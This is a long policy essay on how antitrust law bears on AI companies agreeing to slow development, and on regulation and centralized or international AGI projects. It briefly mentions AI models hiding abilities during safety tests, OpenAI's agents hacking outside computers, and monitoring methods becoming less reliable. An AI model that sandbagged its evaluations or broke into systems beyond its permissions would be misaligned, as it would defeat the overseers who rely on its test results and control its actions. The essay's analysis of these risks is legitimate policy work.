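| Agreed limits on training | Companies never develop some products, or develop them later | High |

Existing statutes protect some of the safer forms of cooperation between companies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, but it does not cover most other dangers from AI. The news site ArcaMax reported that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal of the law.

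The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason. If companies notify the government of a joint project, they are liable only for actual losses instead of three times that amount. Felstead points out that the act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it could cover a joint study of dangerous capabilities but not a joint decision to stop developing them.

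The same act protects organizations that write technical standards, though not the companies that take part in them. Courts generally accept such standards, but companies can abuse the process. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a competing plastic product. AI companies could similarly write a safety standard that only their systems could meet.

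In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. Felstead suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators, although a wish to protect trade secrets could also explain the omission. Either way, the tests did not cover the companies' most capable systems.

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies other developers, who then pause work on similar models until the first developer has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but none can count on its rivals to stop. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the companies have more assurance that their rivals will stop but also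 more legal risk, because one company's failed test still halts another's work. A formal agreement between all the companies offers the most assurance and is the most likely to be illegal.

European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". But it has a written exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. This exception suits joint safety research better than a joint slowdown. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Rivals who can coordinate may likewise hold back safety technology.

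### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies violated section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of their models (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and seek triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

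Much of the plaintiffs' evidence is public. The complaint quotes Amodei's call for limits on the rate of progress and the replies from Musk ("Dario is right"), Altman and Hassabis. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint also uses Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives have met regularly since July. They say OpenAI's global policy chief confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks.

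The subscribers claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that they pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. If the slower improvements make a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, the overcharge is $2 a month.

The suit has several weak points. Courts require evidence that rivals agreed, and four executives who publicly support the same idea may only share an opinion. Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, which was to admit outside evaluators, but that step did not limit how fast OpenAI could develop AI. The case against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because the joint work that OpenAI's policy chief allegedly confirmed involved only the other three companies. American law also generally protects rivals who lobby the government together, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to such lobbying.

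The plaintiffs will also find it difficult to prove harm. They concede in their complaint that the alleged agreement had not yet affected the models on sale. To calculate damages, they would have to estimate how good those models would have been without the agreement, and a comparison with other leading models would not be enough if all the leading developers had slowed down. Their request for a court order is stronger, since the law allows one against a threatened loss. They might cite Anthropic's delay in November as evidence of the agreement, but OpenAI did not announce a matching delay.

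The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled the first case conference for December 23. As of October 3, the court had not certified a class or tested any of the allegations. A California judge dismissed an antitrust claim in another suit by ChatGPT users, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That dismissal is a poor guide to this case because the claim concerned Microsoft making OpenAI use only Microsoft's cloud computing, not an agreement between rival developers.

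All four defendants still signed the White House accord 11 days after the lawsuit. But the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so signing it doesn't show that they would risk agreeing to such a limit.

### A bill to permit coordinated delays

Congress could remove much of this risk. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks on July 23, would create two exemptions from antitrust law. The first would let companies share information and help each other with certain AI security risks. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce those risks, as long as they first notified the Justice Department in writing. They would not need its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

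The bill lists six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or misuse of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
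- unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of those four countries

The list would probably cover an agreement like the one Altman and Brockman proposed in November, which aims to keep AI under human control. Proving that purpose would be difficult. Companies would have to show that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the agreement served another purpose. A slowdown can also save money or protect the leading company's position, so plaintiffs would search the companies' internal messages for commercial motives. The purpose test matters more because the bill's explicit ban on price fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies only to the exemption for sharing information.

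Even if the companies proved their purpose, the attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that would probably increase the listed risks overall. Those risks include China's development of dangerous AI. An administration that wanted American companies to go faster could therefore argue that a slowdown would help China and make everyone less safe.

The Justice Department would also have to keep the companies' notices secret. This would protect sensitive details about vulnerabilities but make it harder for customers and researchers to judge whether a delay was justified.

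PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* reports that the Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and its *H.R. 9914 (119th) Legislative Design* lists the House version at the same stage. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presents the bill mainly as a defense against foreign rivals that train their models on the answers of American models. Lawmakers who support that goal may not want a slowdown. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who sits on the Senate Judiciary Committee, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

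### Do the companies need an exemption?

Uncertainty about competition law may lead a company's lawyers to advise against a safety project that a court would find lawful. Felstead wants to reduce that uncertainty without giving AI companies a general exemption. He proposes amending the joint research act to allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, expire after a set time and are open to review. He also wants federal agencies to replace the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024.

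New guidelines would be quicker than a law but would protect companies less. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that they would not bind private plaintiffs like the four subscribers or stop claims under state law. The article is not neutral, since its writers helped develop an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors, but it gives an example of what current antitrust law might prevent. The government has asked developers for a voluntary 30-day review of new frontier models before release. If several companies were willing to allow 90 days, each might fear losing customers by doing so alone, but an agreement to wait together could be illegal.

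Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter foreign companies that copy their models. This is useful evidence that antitrust concerns make the members cautious, because they have a strong commercial interest in stopping the copying. It is weaker evidence that they would slow down if the law allowed it, since that would cost them revenue.

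*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse" and proposes structuring the safety talks properly instead, until Washington provides real leadership. There is good reason for suspicion, since companies can blame antitrust law for their failure to cooperate when they never wanted to, and an exemption could let them spend less on competing and call it safety. Altman himself said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin giving the public more confidence in its safety.

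Even without an exemption from competition law, AI companies could discuss threats, compare tests and propose standards at fairly low legal risk if government officials ran the talks, kept prices and release plans off the agenda, and published a record of each meeting. But if the companies agreed on how fast to develop AI, those records would not protect them and would give a plaintiff better evidence. The case against an exemption is therefore strong for talks about safety methods but much weaker for a binding slowdown.

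### Authorizing a slowdown or requiring one

A president's encouragement would not make such an agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' argument that they could coordinate to raise prices because federal officials had known of the plan and tacitly approved it. Developers that added a limit on how fast they develop AI to the White House accord would need clearer legal authority than Trump's support.

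The Defense Production Act already provides a limited form of that authority. It lets the government sponsor and supervise voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is doubtful whether the act could cover an agreement to develop less of something, because its main purpose is to secure supplies.

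The government could instead set the limit itself. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. A mandatory limit would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement, and lawmakers could set it with customers and the public in mind.

Antitrust law only partly supports the premise that voluntary coordination will fail, because Congress could permit the strongest agreements to slow down. If developers gained an exemption and still did not agree on a limit, that would be good evidence that the main obstacle was commercial. A government that wanted a slowdown would then have to require one.

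## Legal limits that leave development in private hands

A government can require a slowdown without taking frontier AI development away from private companies. It can make them assess their risks, require approval before they release a model, limit the scale or speed of development, or ban systems above a certain level of capability. Each of these rules would bind domestic rivals equally, but a company can often obey a rule about one part of development and keep competing in another.

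California already has a disclosure law, SB 53. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed that the U.S. government require safety tests for frontier models and block dangerous ones, much as it does with aircraft. His November essay extended the plan to cover models that companies use only internally and the pace of progress. The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence.

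| Text | What triggers it | Who decides | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | The developer sets its own safety limits, and the state can seek fines | In force since January 2026 |
| Amodei's June proposal | Training a model above a computing threshold | The government, using outside test results | Company proposal |
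| Amodei's November principles | Training, internal use or release of a frontier model | The government, using outside test results | Outline for a law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Matching human performance across a broad range of tasks | A new cabinet-level agency | Bill, not passed |

### Risk assessment and audit

Under SB 53, a covered developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also submit summaries to the state of the risks from its internal use of models. All covered developers must report on each new frontier model they release and normally have 15 days to report critical safety incidents.

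The law makes it harder for companies to hide what they are doing, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Each developer chooses how much risk to accept, so a company could publish a vague framework, which would be hard to violate, and train its next model as fast as before. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate.

Amodei supported SB 53 because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, and disclosure would provide evidence for more precise rules later. He now thinks there is enough evidence for binding rules. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei's November plan would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally.

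Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes a stricter version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Companies would at first only notify the government of a large training run. Later they would have to argue in writing that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually they would need approval to start, of the kind already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. It helps to decide before training, because a company that has already spent $10 billion on a model will fight much harder to use it.

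### Approval before release

Amodei's June proposal would require outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its deployment.

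A law against selling models that haven't passed safety tests would remove much of the reward for skipping the tests. A careful company would no longer lose customers to a rival that released an untested model. The airline industry provides some support for this approach, since accident risk did not rise when airlines began competing more freely under the FAA's safety rules.

But the comparison with aircraft has a serious flaw, because an unreleased AI model can break into outside computers, as OpenAI's agents did, and speed up research on its successor. An airplane in a hangar poses little danger to the public and can't help design the next airplane.

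Suppose approval takes three months and a company's newest model doubles the speed of its research. During the review, the company can use that model to do research that would previously have taken six months. Its rivals can do the same, so the companies keep racing with models that the public cannot use. A company could even submit a weaker model for approval and keep its best one for research. It would lose some revenue by selling an inferior product, but its technical lead could still grow.

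Release approval could also make a voluntary slowdown harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay between building and releasing an AI system gives a company more time to cheat on an agreement unnoticed. A government review before release would give it more such time, unless inspectors also reported on systems still in development.

In November, Amodei proposed that the government be able to block training and internal use as well as release. Anthropic had already delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay suggests that limits on internal use are practical, although inspectors would need enough access to know which models exist and who is using them.

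### Limits on scale and speed

Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The Straits Times reported that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times the 14-day wait Anthropic adopted voluntarily. The difference is some evidence that a company will accept a stricter limit if its rivals must follow it too.

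A company can keep working with its previous model during the wait, so its next model is delayed by less than the length of the wait. If the new model makes research k times as fast as the previous one did and the company must wait W days to use it, the next model arrives W(1 − 1/k) days later than it would without the wait. The table applies this formula to a company that would otherwise produce a new model every 120 days.

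| Effect of the new model on research speed | Time to next model with a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 percent faster** | 122 days | 130 days | 135 days |
| **Twice as fast** | 127 days | 150 days | 165 days |

The wait therefore slows companies most when each new model greatly speeds up research, which is when self-improvement is most dangerous. It also reduces the reward for finishing one early, because the company can't use the model right away to extend its lead.

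A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as a significant advance. It could also label its capabilities research as safety research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Anthropic still lets its safety and security staff use a new model during the 14 days. That exception is sensible, but inspectors would have to check that work done under it wasn't also making the next model more capable.

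The fifth principle would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to the government either limiting the computing power companies use for AI research and development or blocking training and deployment until safeguards catch up. Amodei is more enthusiastic about the second option, because it gives companies an incentive to make their technology safer. He suggested that Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is necessary.

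Under a rule that blocks training until safeguards are adequate, a company that solves a safety problem can proceed with training before its rivals. Competition would reward safety, but only if the regulator's tests could distinguish a safe model from one that merely passes. Pachocki's warning that OpenAI's main monitoring method is becoming less reliable is a reason to doubt that tests could do this. A limit on computing power is less precise, but it still works when nobody knows how to test for safety.

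Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how inspectors could enforce such a limit. Companies would log who used each group of chips, for how long and for what purpose. In their example, a company reduces capability research from 66 to 20 percent of its computing power and uses 51 percent to serve customers. They concede that their basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of the company's total computing power, a company that reported using 20 percent for capability research could be using 26 percent.

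Belfield suggests giving access to large numbers of advanced chips only to those who accept oversight. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A slow reply might indicate that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run, without disclosing what the company was computing.

Even a well-enforced limit can lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company could then quickly move its computing power back to capability research. Similarly, a company would finish a waiting period with a capable model ready for use. A government would therefore need to lift either limit gradually.

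### What the law should measure

A law needs to specify which models or companies it covers. Lawmakers often set this by training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. Companies can estimate compute before training a model, but they often learn what the model can do only afterward. A high threshold also exempts small companies.

But companies keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points to Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with that many operations or fewer is not a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is. backslashN also worries that dangerous training could soon fit on computers too small for governments to monitor. Another forum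 member replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, which would be consistent with the disclosure.

Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but they would have to keep lowering it. If the number of operations needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take only a quarter as many in two years. A threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover many more companies.

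Test scores measure capability more directly. Companies normally want high scores, but a legal limit would give them a reason to score badly. A company could train a model to hide an ability during testing, or add tools after testing that make the model more powerful. Regulators could keep their tests secret and try to draw out hidden abilities, but they would get the results only after the company had built the model.

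Perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki favors, also misses some progress. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If frontier companies followed the same pattern, a cap on perplexity could slow their progress by about half at most.

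The speed of research inside a company is closest to what Amodei wants to limit, but it is the hardest to verify. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. METR has tried to estimate the speed from outside. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

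METR said its estimate was substantially uncertain. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence because it might help competitors use similar techniques. A regulator could demand that evidence and keep it confidential but would still have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI.

No single measure is reliable enough, so a more workable law would use computing power and research spending to decide which companies must report, then use tests and inspections to decide what those companies may do. A company that trained efficiently enough to stay below the computing threshold would still have to report because of its research spending.

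### Banning superintelligence

According to its summary, Sanders and Casar's bill would have a new federal agency monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The pause on advanced AI would last until the agency had set up rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke or evaded the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which generally means forced dissolution. The sponsors announced the bill on September 3 without releasing its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

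Prison sentences could deter executives whose company could never pay for a disaster, and who therefore have little to fear from liability law.

The ban would remove the biggest prize in the American race, since no company could legally be first to build superintelligence. Companies could still compete to get as close to the legal limit as possible. While the ban lasted, they could buy chips, hire researchers and plan their next training runs, so that they could move quickly once it ended.

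The bill's definition of superintelligence is also broad. The summary doesn't specify whether a system must match an average person or an expert, and the definition includes any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Read literally, the ban might cover models already on sale. A separate definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to the danger the sponsors describe but much harder to test for safely.

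A 2025 Senate bill uses a narrower definition. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it describes superintelligence as AI that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control. This would exclude more ordinary products but might make it easier for companies to argue that a dangerous system didn't qualify. A company could also split the work among several specialized systems that together do what the law forbids one system to do.

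Sanders has also proposed a national ban on new data centers. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence but opposes a data center ban. It argues that companies unable to build data centers in the United States would instead improve their algorithms, use their existing computers better, or build abroad. It cites an estimate that training a model equivalent to GPT-2 once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73.

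These are good reasons to think a construction ban would not prevent superintelligence, but a ban could still delay it. A shortage of computing power would slow experiments even if algorithms kept improving.

ControlAI also distinguishes superintelligence from the computers and existing AI systems that could help someone build it. Those have valuable civilian and military uses, so a country that gave them up while others kept them would weaken itself. ControlAI argues that superintelligence is uncontrollable and would threaten the country that built it, so a country would benefit from banning it even if others did not. This depends on nobody being able to control it. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would see a ban as giving up a major advantage.

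Enforcing a ban before anyone builds superintelligence would require inspectors to monitor how companies use their computers. ControlAI accepts this and proposes international rules for data centers that would take effect only once enough countries had joined. Its position therefore allows strict oversight of data centers but not a halt to their construction by one country alone.

### Whether these rules protect the leading companies

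Sacks and other critics suspect that leading AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of regulatory capture. The concern is reasonable because complying with a rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If safety tests cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 percent of its revenue on them, while a company with $100 million in sales would spend 20 percent.

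Regulation can shut out competitors, as it did in U.S. aviation. From 1950 to 1974, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares, received 79 applications from companies to enter the scheduled domestic market and approved none. The FAA regulated safety separately, so a government can enforce safety standards without deciding how many companies may compete.

The FAA also shows how a regulator can become too dependent on the companies it oversees. It let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on developers for its experts and tests could make similar mistakes.

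There is less evidence of capture in AI itself, partly because the strictest proposals are not yet law. Anthropic's support for rules fits the theory, but OpenAI's alleged efforts to weaken state audit requirements do not fit it well, since a company that expected rules to protect it would have less reason to fight them. Karpf, who objects to entrusting Amodei with so much power, calls the unregulated race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He wants rules over which the leading companies have less influence.

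The design of a law can limit the advantage it gives large companies. Amodei's November framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh, so most startups would avoid its costs. But a threshold based on revenue alone could miss a new company with billions of dollars in investment and no sales. Spending on computing power would be a better guide to whether that company could build a dangerous model.

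The effect of a speed limit on competition also depends on its form. If every company could use 20 percent of its computing power for capability research, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival could still do ten times as much research and would largely keep its advantage. A shared ceiling on capability would let followers catch up, so the leading company would have less to gain from supporting it.

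An independent regulator could assign and pay the testers, so that developers could not choose lenient ones. It would also need protection from politicians, who could otherwise have it block models from companies they disliked. Amodei's June proposal would limit the power to block models to the four dangers it names and include safeguards against favoritism. Published standards, written reasons for each decision and a right to appeal would make such abuse easier to challenge.

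Different rules in every state would also favor companies with large legal departments. A single federal standard would cost less to follow, but companies could use a weak one to override stronger state laws. Anthropic's framework *Policy on the AI Exponential*, released with Amodei's June essay, says that Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

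Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and have made AI regulation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a binding federal limit would need substantial Republican support.

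## Moving frontier development to a public or international body

Legal limits can slow competition between companies but don't end it. Some critics would end it with a single project, in which only one public, international or licensed body may develop frontier AI. If companies take risks because a rival might overtake them, a developer with no rivals would not have that reason to take risks. *Taking control* (2023) makes this case for an international institution that could study powerful AI "without getting locked into a dangerous race".

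Gan's race model supports the argument. Three racing labs in the model refuse a month's delay unless it removes at least 8.25 percent of the hazard. A lab with no rivals accepts the delay if it removes at least 0.25 percent, because it has no contest to lose. Three labs under a common rule would also settle at 0.25 percent, but each would gain by cheating, a problem that a lone developer avoids.

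### What a single project would change

A single project could stop training for six months without losing customers to a domestic rival. Its researchers could share every safety finding with one another immediately, because none would work for a competitor. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the project could better balance safety research with development, but would still have to decide when to restrict its own work.

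Governments have their own reasons to hurry. NASA had no American competitor in crewed spaceflight in January 1986, when it launched the space shuttle Challenger despite warnings from a contractor's engineers that cold weather could make a seal fail. All seven astronauts died. A presidential commission found that pressure to keep up an ambitious flight schedule had contributed to the disaster.

Such pressure could cancel much of the benefit. Suppose an official facing an election values success a year from now only a little over half as much as success today, a discount rate of about 5 percent a month. In Gan's model, the official would reject any month's delay that removed less than 5 percent of hazard. Two racing companies have the same threshold in Gan's two-lab case, where the prize is 60 percent of the value at stake.

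Teams inside the project might also compete for computing power and promotion. Rivalry with other countries would continue, and a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China could find pausing politically harder. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises both problems in its 2024 note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*

### Five designs

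| Design | Who owns it | Who pays | Who decides | What happens to existing companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **National project** | One government | Taxpayers | That government | The state buys them, seizes them or makes them contractors |
| **Exclusive consortium** | Member countries | Member countries | Member countries, under a treaty | They stop training above a computing threshold |
| **Joint laboratory** | Member countries | Member countries | Member countries, with expert advice | They carry on as before |
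| **Shareholding organization** | Countries and private investors | The shareholders | The United States on most matters, a larger coalition on major ones | They build the project's models under contract |
| **Allied partnership** | The U.S. government, allies and companies | All three | The U.S. government, after consulting the others | They join, or go without the newest chips |

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for nationalization, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" should not control. Buying Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost about $2.35 trillion at their latest valuations, roughly a third of annual federal spending. Seizing them would invite long lawsuits. The government might avoid both the expense and the lawsuits by using the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept its contracts and to control who gets chips.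 Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that this could amount to a ban on frontier training elsewhere, but that its feasibility is contested.

Taking a small government stake in every company is a much weaker measure. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Altman has reportedly suggested giving U.S. sovereign funds 5 percent of each leading developer (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, 2026). The stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $118 billion. The companies would still compete, and the government would lose money whenever a safety rule lowered their value.

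The exclusive consortium is the most restrictive design. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that member countries run the world's only advanced AI facility and outlaw large training runs anywhere else. Cloud companies would block prohibited runs, and export controls would keep chips from countries that did not comply. The consortium would start with systems about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. If it could not prove them safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence.

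Hausenloy and colleagues suggest banning training runs outside the international body that use more than 10^24 computing operations. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times that many, so the ban would probably cover many of the models that companies now sell. They leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban and what laws would enforce it, although the plan depends on both.

The joint laboratory is inspired by CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members jointly fund machines that few could afford alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a "CERN for AI" could build frontier models, study only safety, or provide computing power to researchers. A cautious public laboratory might lead its private rivals to race less, as UChicago Harris suggested, but it would not replace them. The laboratory proposed in *CERN for AI*, by the International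 Center for Future Generations, would help Europe build its own frontier models, adding a competitor to the race.

The center's later plan, *Building CERN for AI*, puts the cost at 30 billion euros or more. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion for infrastructure in a single year, so a laboratory on that budget would struggle to take the lead. CERN is also a poor model for a project that needs secrecy. Rival countries can work together at CERN because particle physics has few military uses, but a stolen frontier model could be a serious threat.

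Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a shareholding organization with nine founding countries. They are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale.

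The United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founding countries. The consent requirement matters because equity bought by companies would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that carried votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to reach two-thirds alone. As a further check, leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers.

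This project would initially speed up AI development by paying for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, in order to gain a lead big enough to allow pauses later. People who want a slowdown now would have to accept faster progress in return for a promise to slow down later.

Belfield's partnership, described in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, resembles the program that produced the F-35 fighter jet, in which allies shared the costs and private contractors did the work. It would begin with a pilot project and expand if that went well. Chipmakers would then sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership. Other firms could buy those chips once a newer generation arrived. Companies outside the partnership would therefore lack the equipment for frontier development, although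 no law would ban them from doing it.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, and last on feasibility. These rankings are judgments rather than measurements, and the F-35 program, itself a joint project among allies, is notorious for delays and cost overruns. Belfield also expected frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies. Since then, SpaceX and Anthropic have raised more than $156 billion from the public, which weakens the argument that developers will need government money.

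### Safeguards inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the U.S. government should centralize AGI development, but recommends seven safeguards in case it does:

- Technical staff report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability.
- Both staff and leaders can start an emergency pause, and the project must show that continuing is safe before it passes each checkpoint.
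- A board of technical experts can block new training runs or wider permissions for a model, using authority granted by Congress.
- Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- A geopolitics division follows foreign projects and plans for crises, including a stolen model or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
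- Engineers develop ways to verify an international agreement, possibly with controls built into chips.
- The board limits how much authority AI systems have over the project's own research.

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a channel for urgent intelligence that the U.S. government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision would also have a formal way to get the dispute resolved, and could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them.

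Faster reporting and a board with real authority might have helped at OpenAI, where executives reportedly dismissed warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. But Congress could require most of these safeguards at private companies too, so although they would make a single project safer, they are not a reason for the government to create one.

### The nuclear monopoly and Intelsat

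The United States has kept a dangerous technology out of private hands before. According to *Nuclear Power*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the Army's nuclear program to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government ownership of all special nuclear material, which can fuel reactors or bombs.

Critics soon complained that the law limited private enterprise and created needless secrecy, according to *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. After the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, extreme secrecy seemed obsolete and the United States had more need of allies, *Atomic Energy Acts* explains. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own nuclear facilities and use nuclear material, although the commission kept legal title to the material until 1964.

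Congress can therefore create a monopoly over a technology and loosen it later. But the arms race continued without commercial competition. The U.S. stockpile grew from 9 bombs in 1946 to more than 1,100 in 1953.

Public ownership of nuclear weapons development did not protect outsiders. The Atomic Energy Commission tested weapons above ground in Nevada while assuring people downwind that they were safe. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the government was immune from their lawsuit, and Congress created a compensation program only in 1990. A private company would not normally have that immunity, so moving AI development into government could make it harder for victims to collect damages.

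The comparison with AI has limits. The government already owned the nuclear program in 1946, so it had no shareholders to compensate or customers to cut off. Bombs also need scarce material produced in enormous plants, whereas anyone who steals a trained model can copy it.

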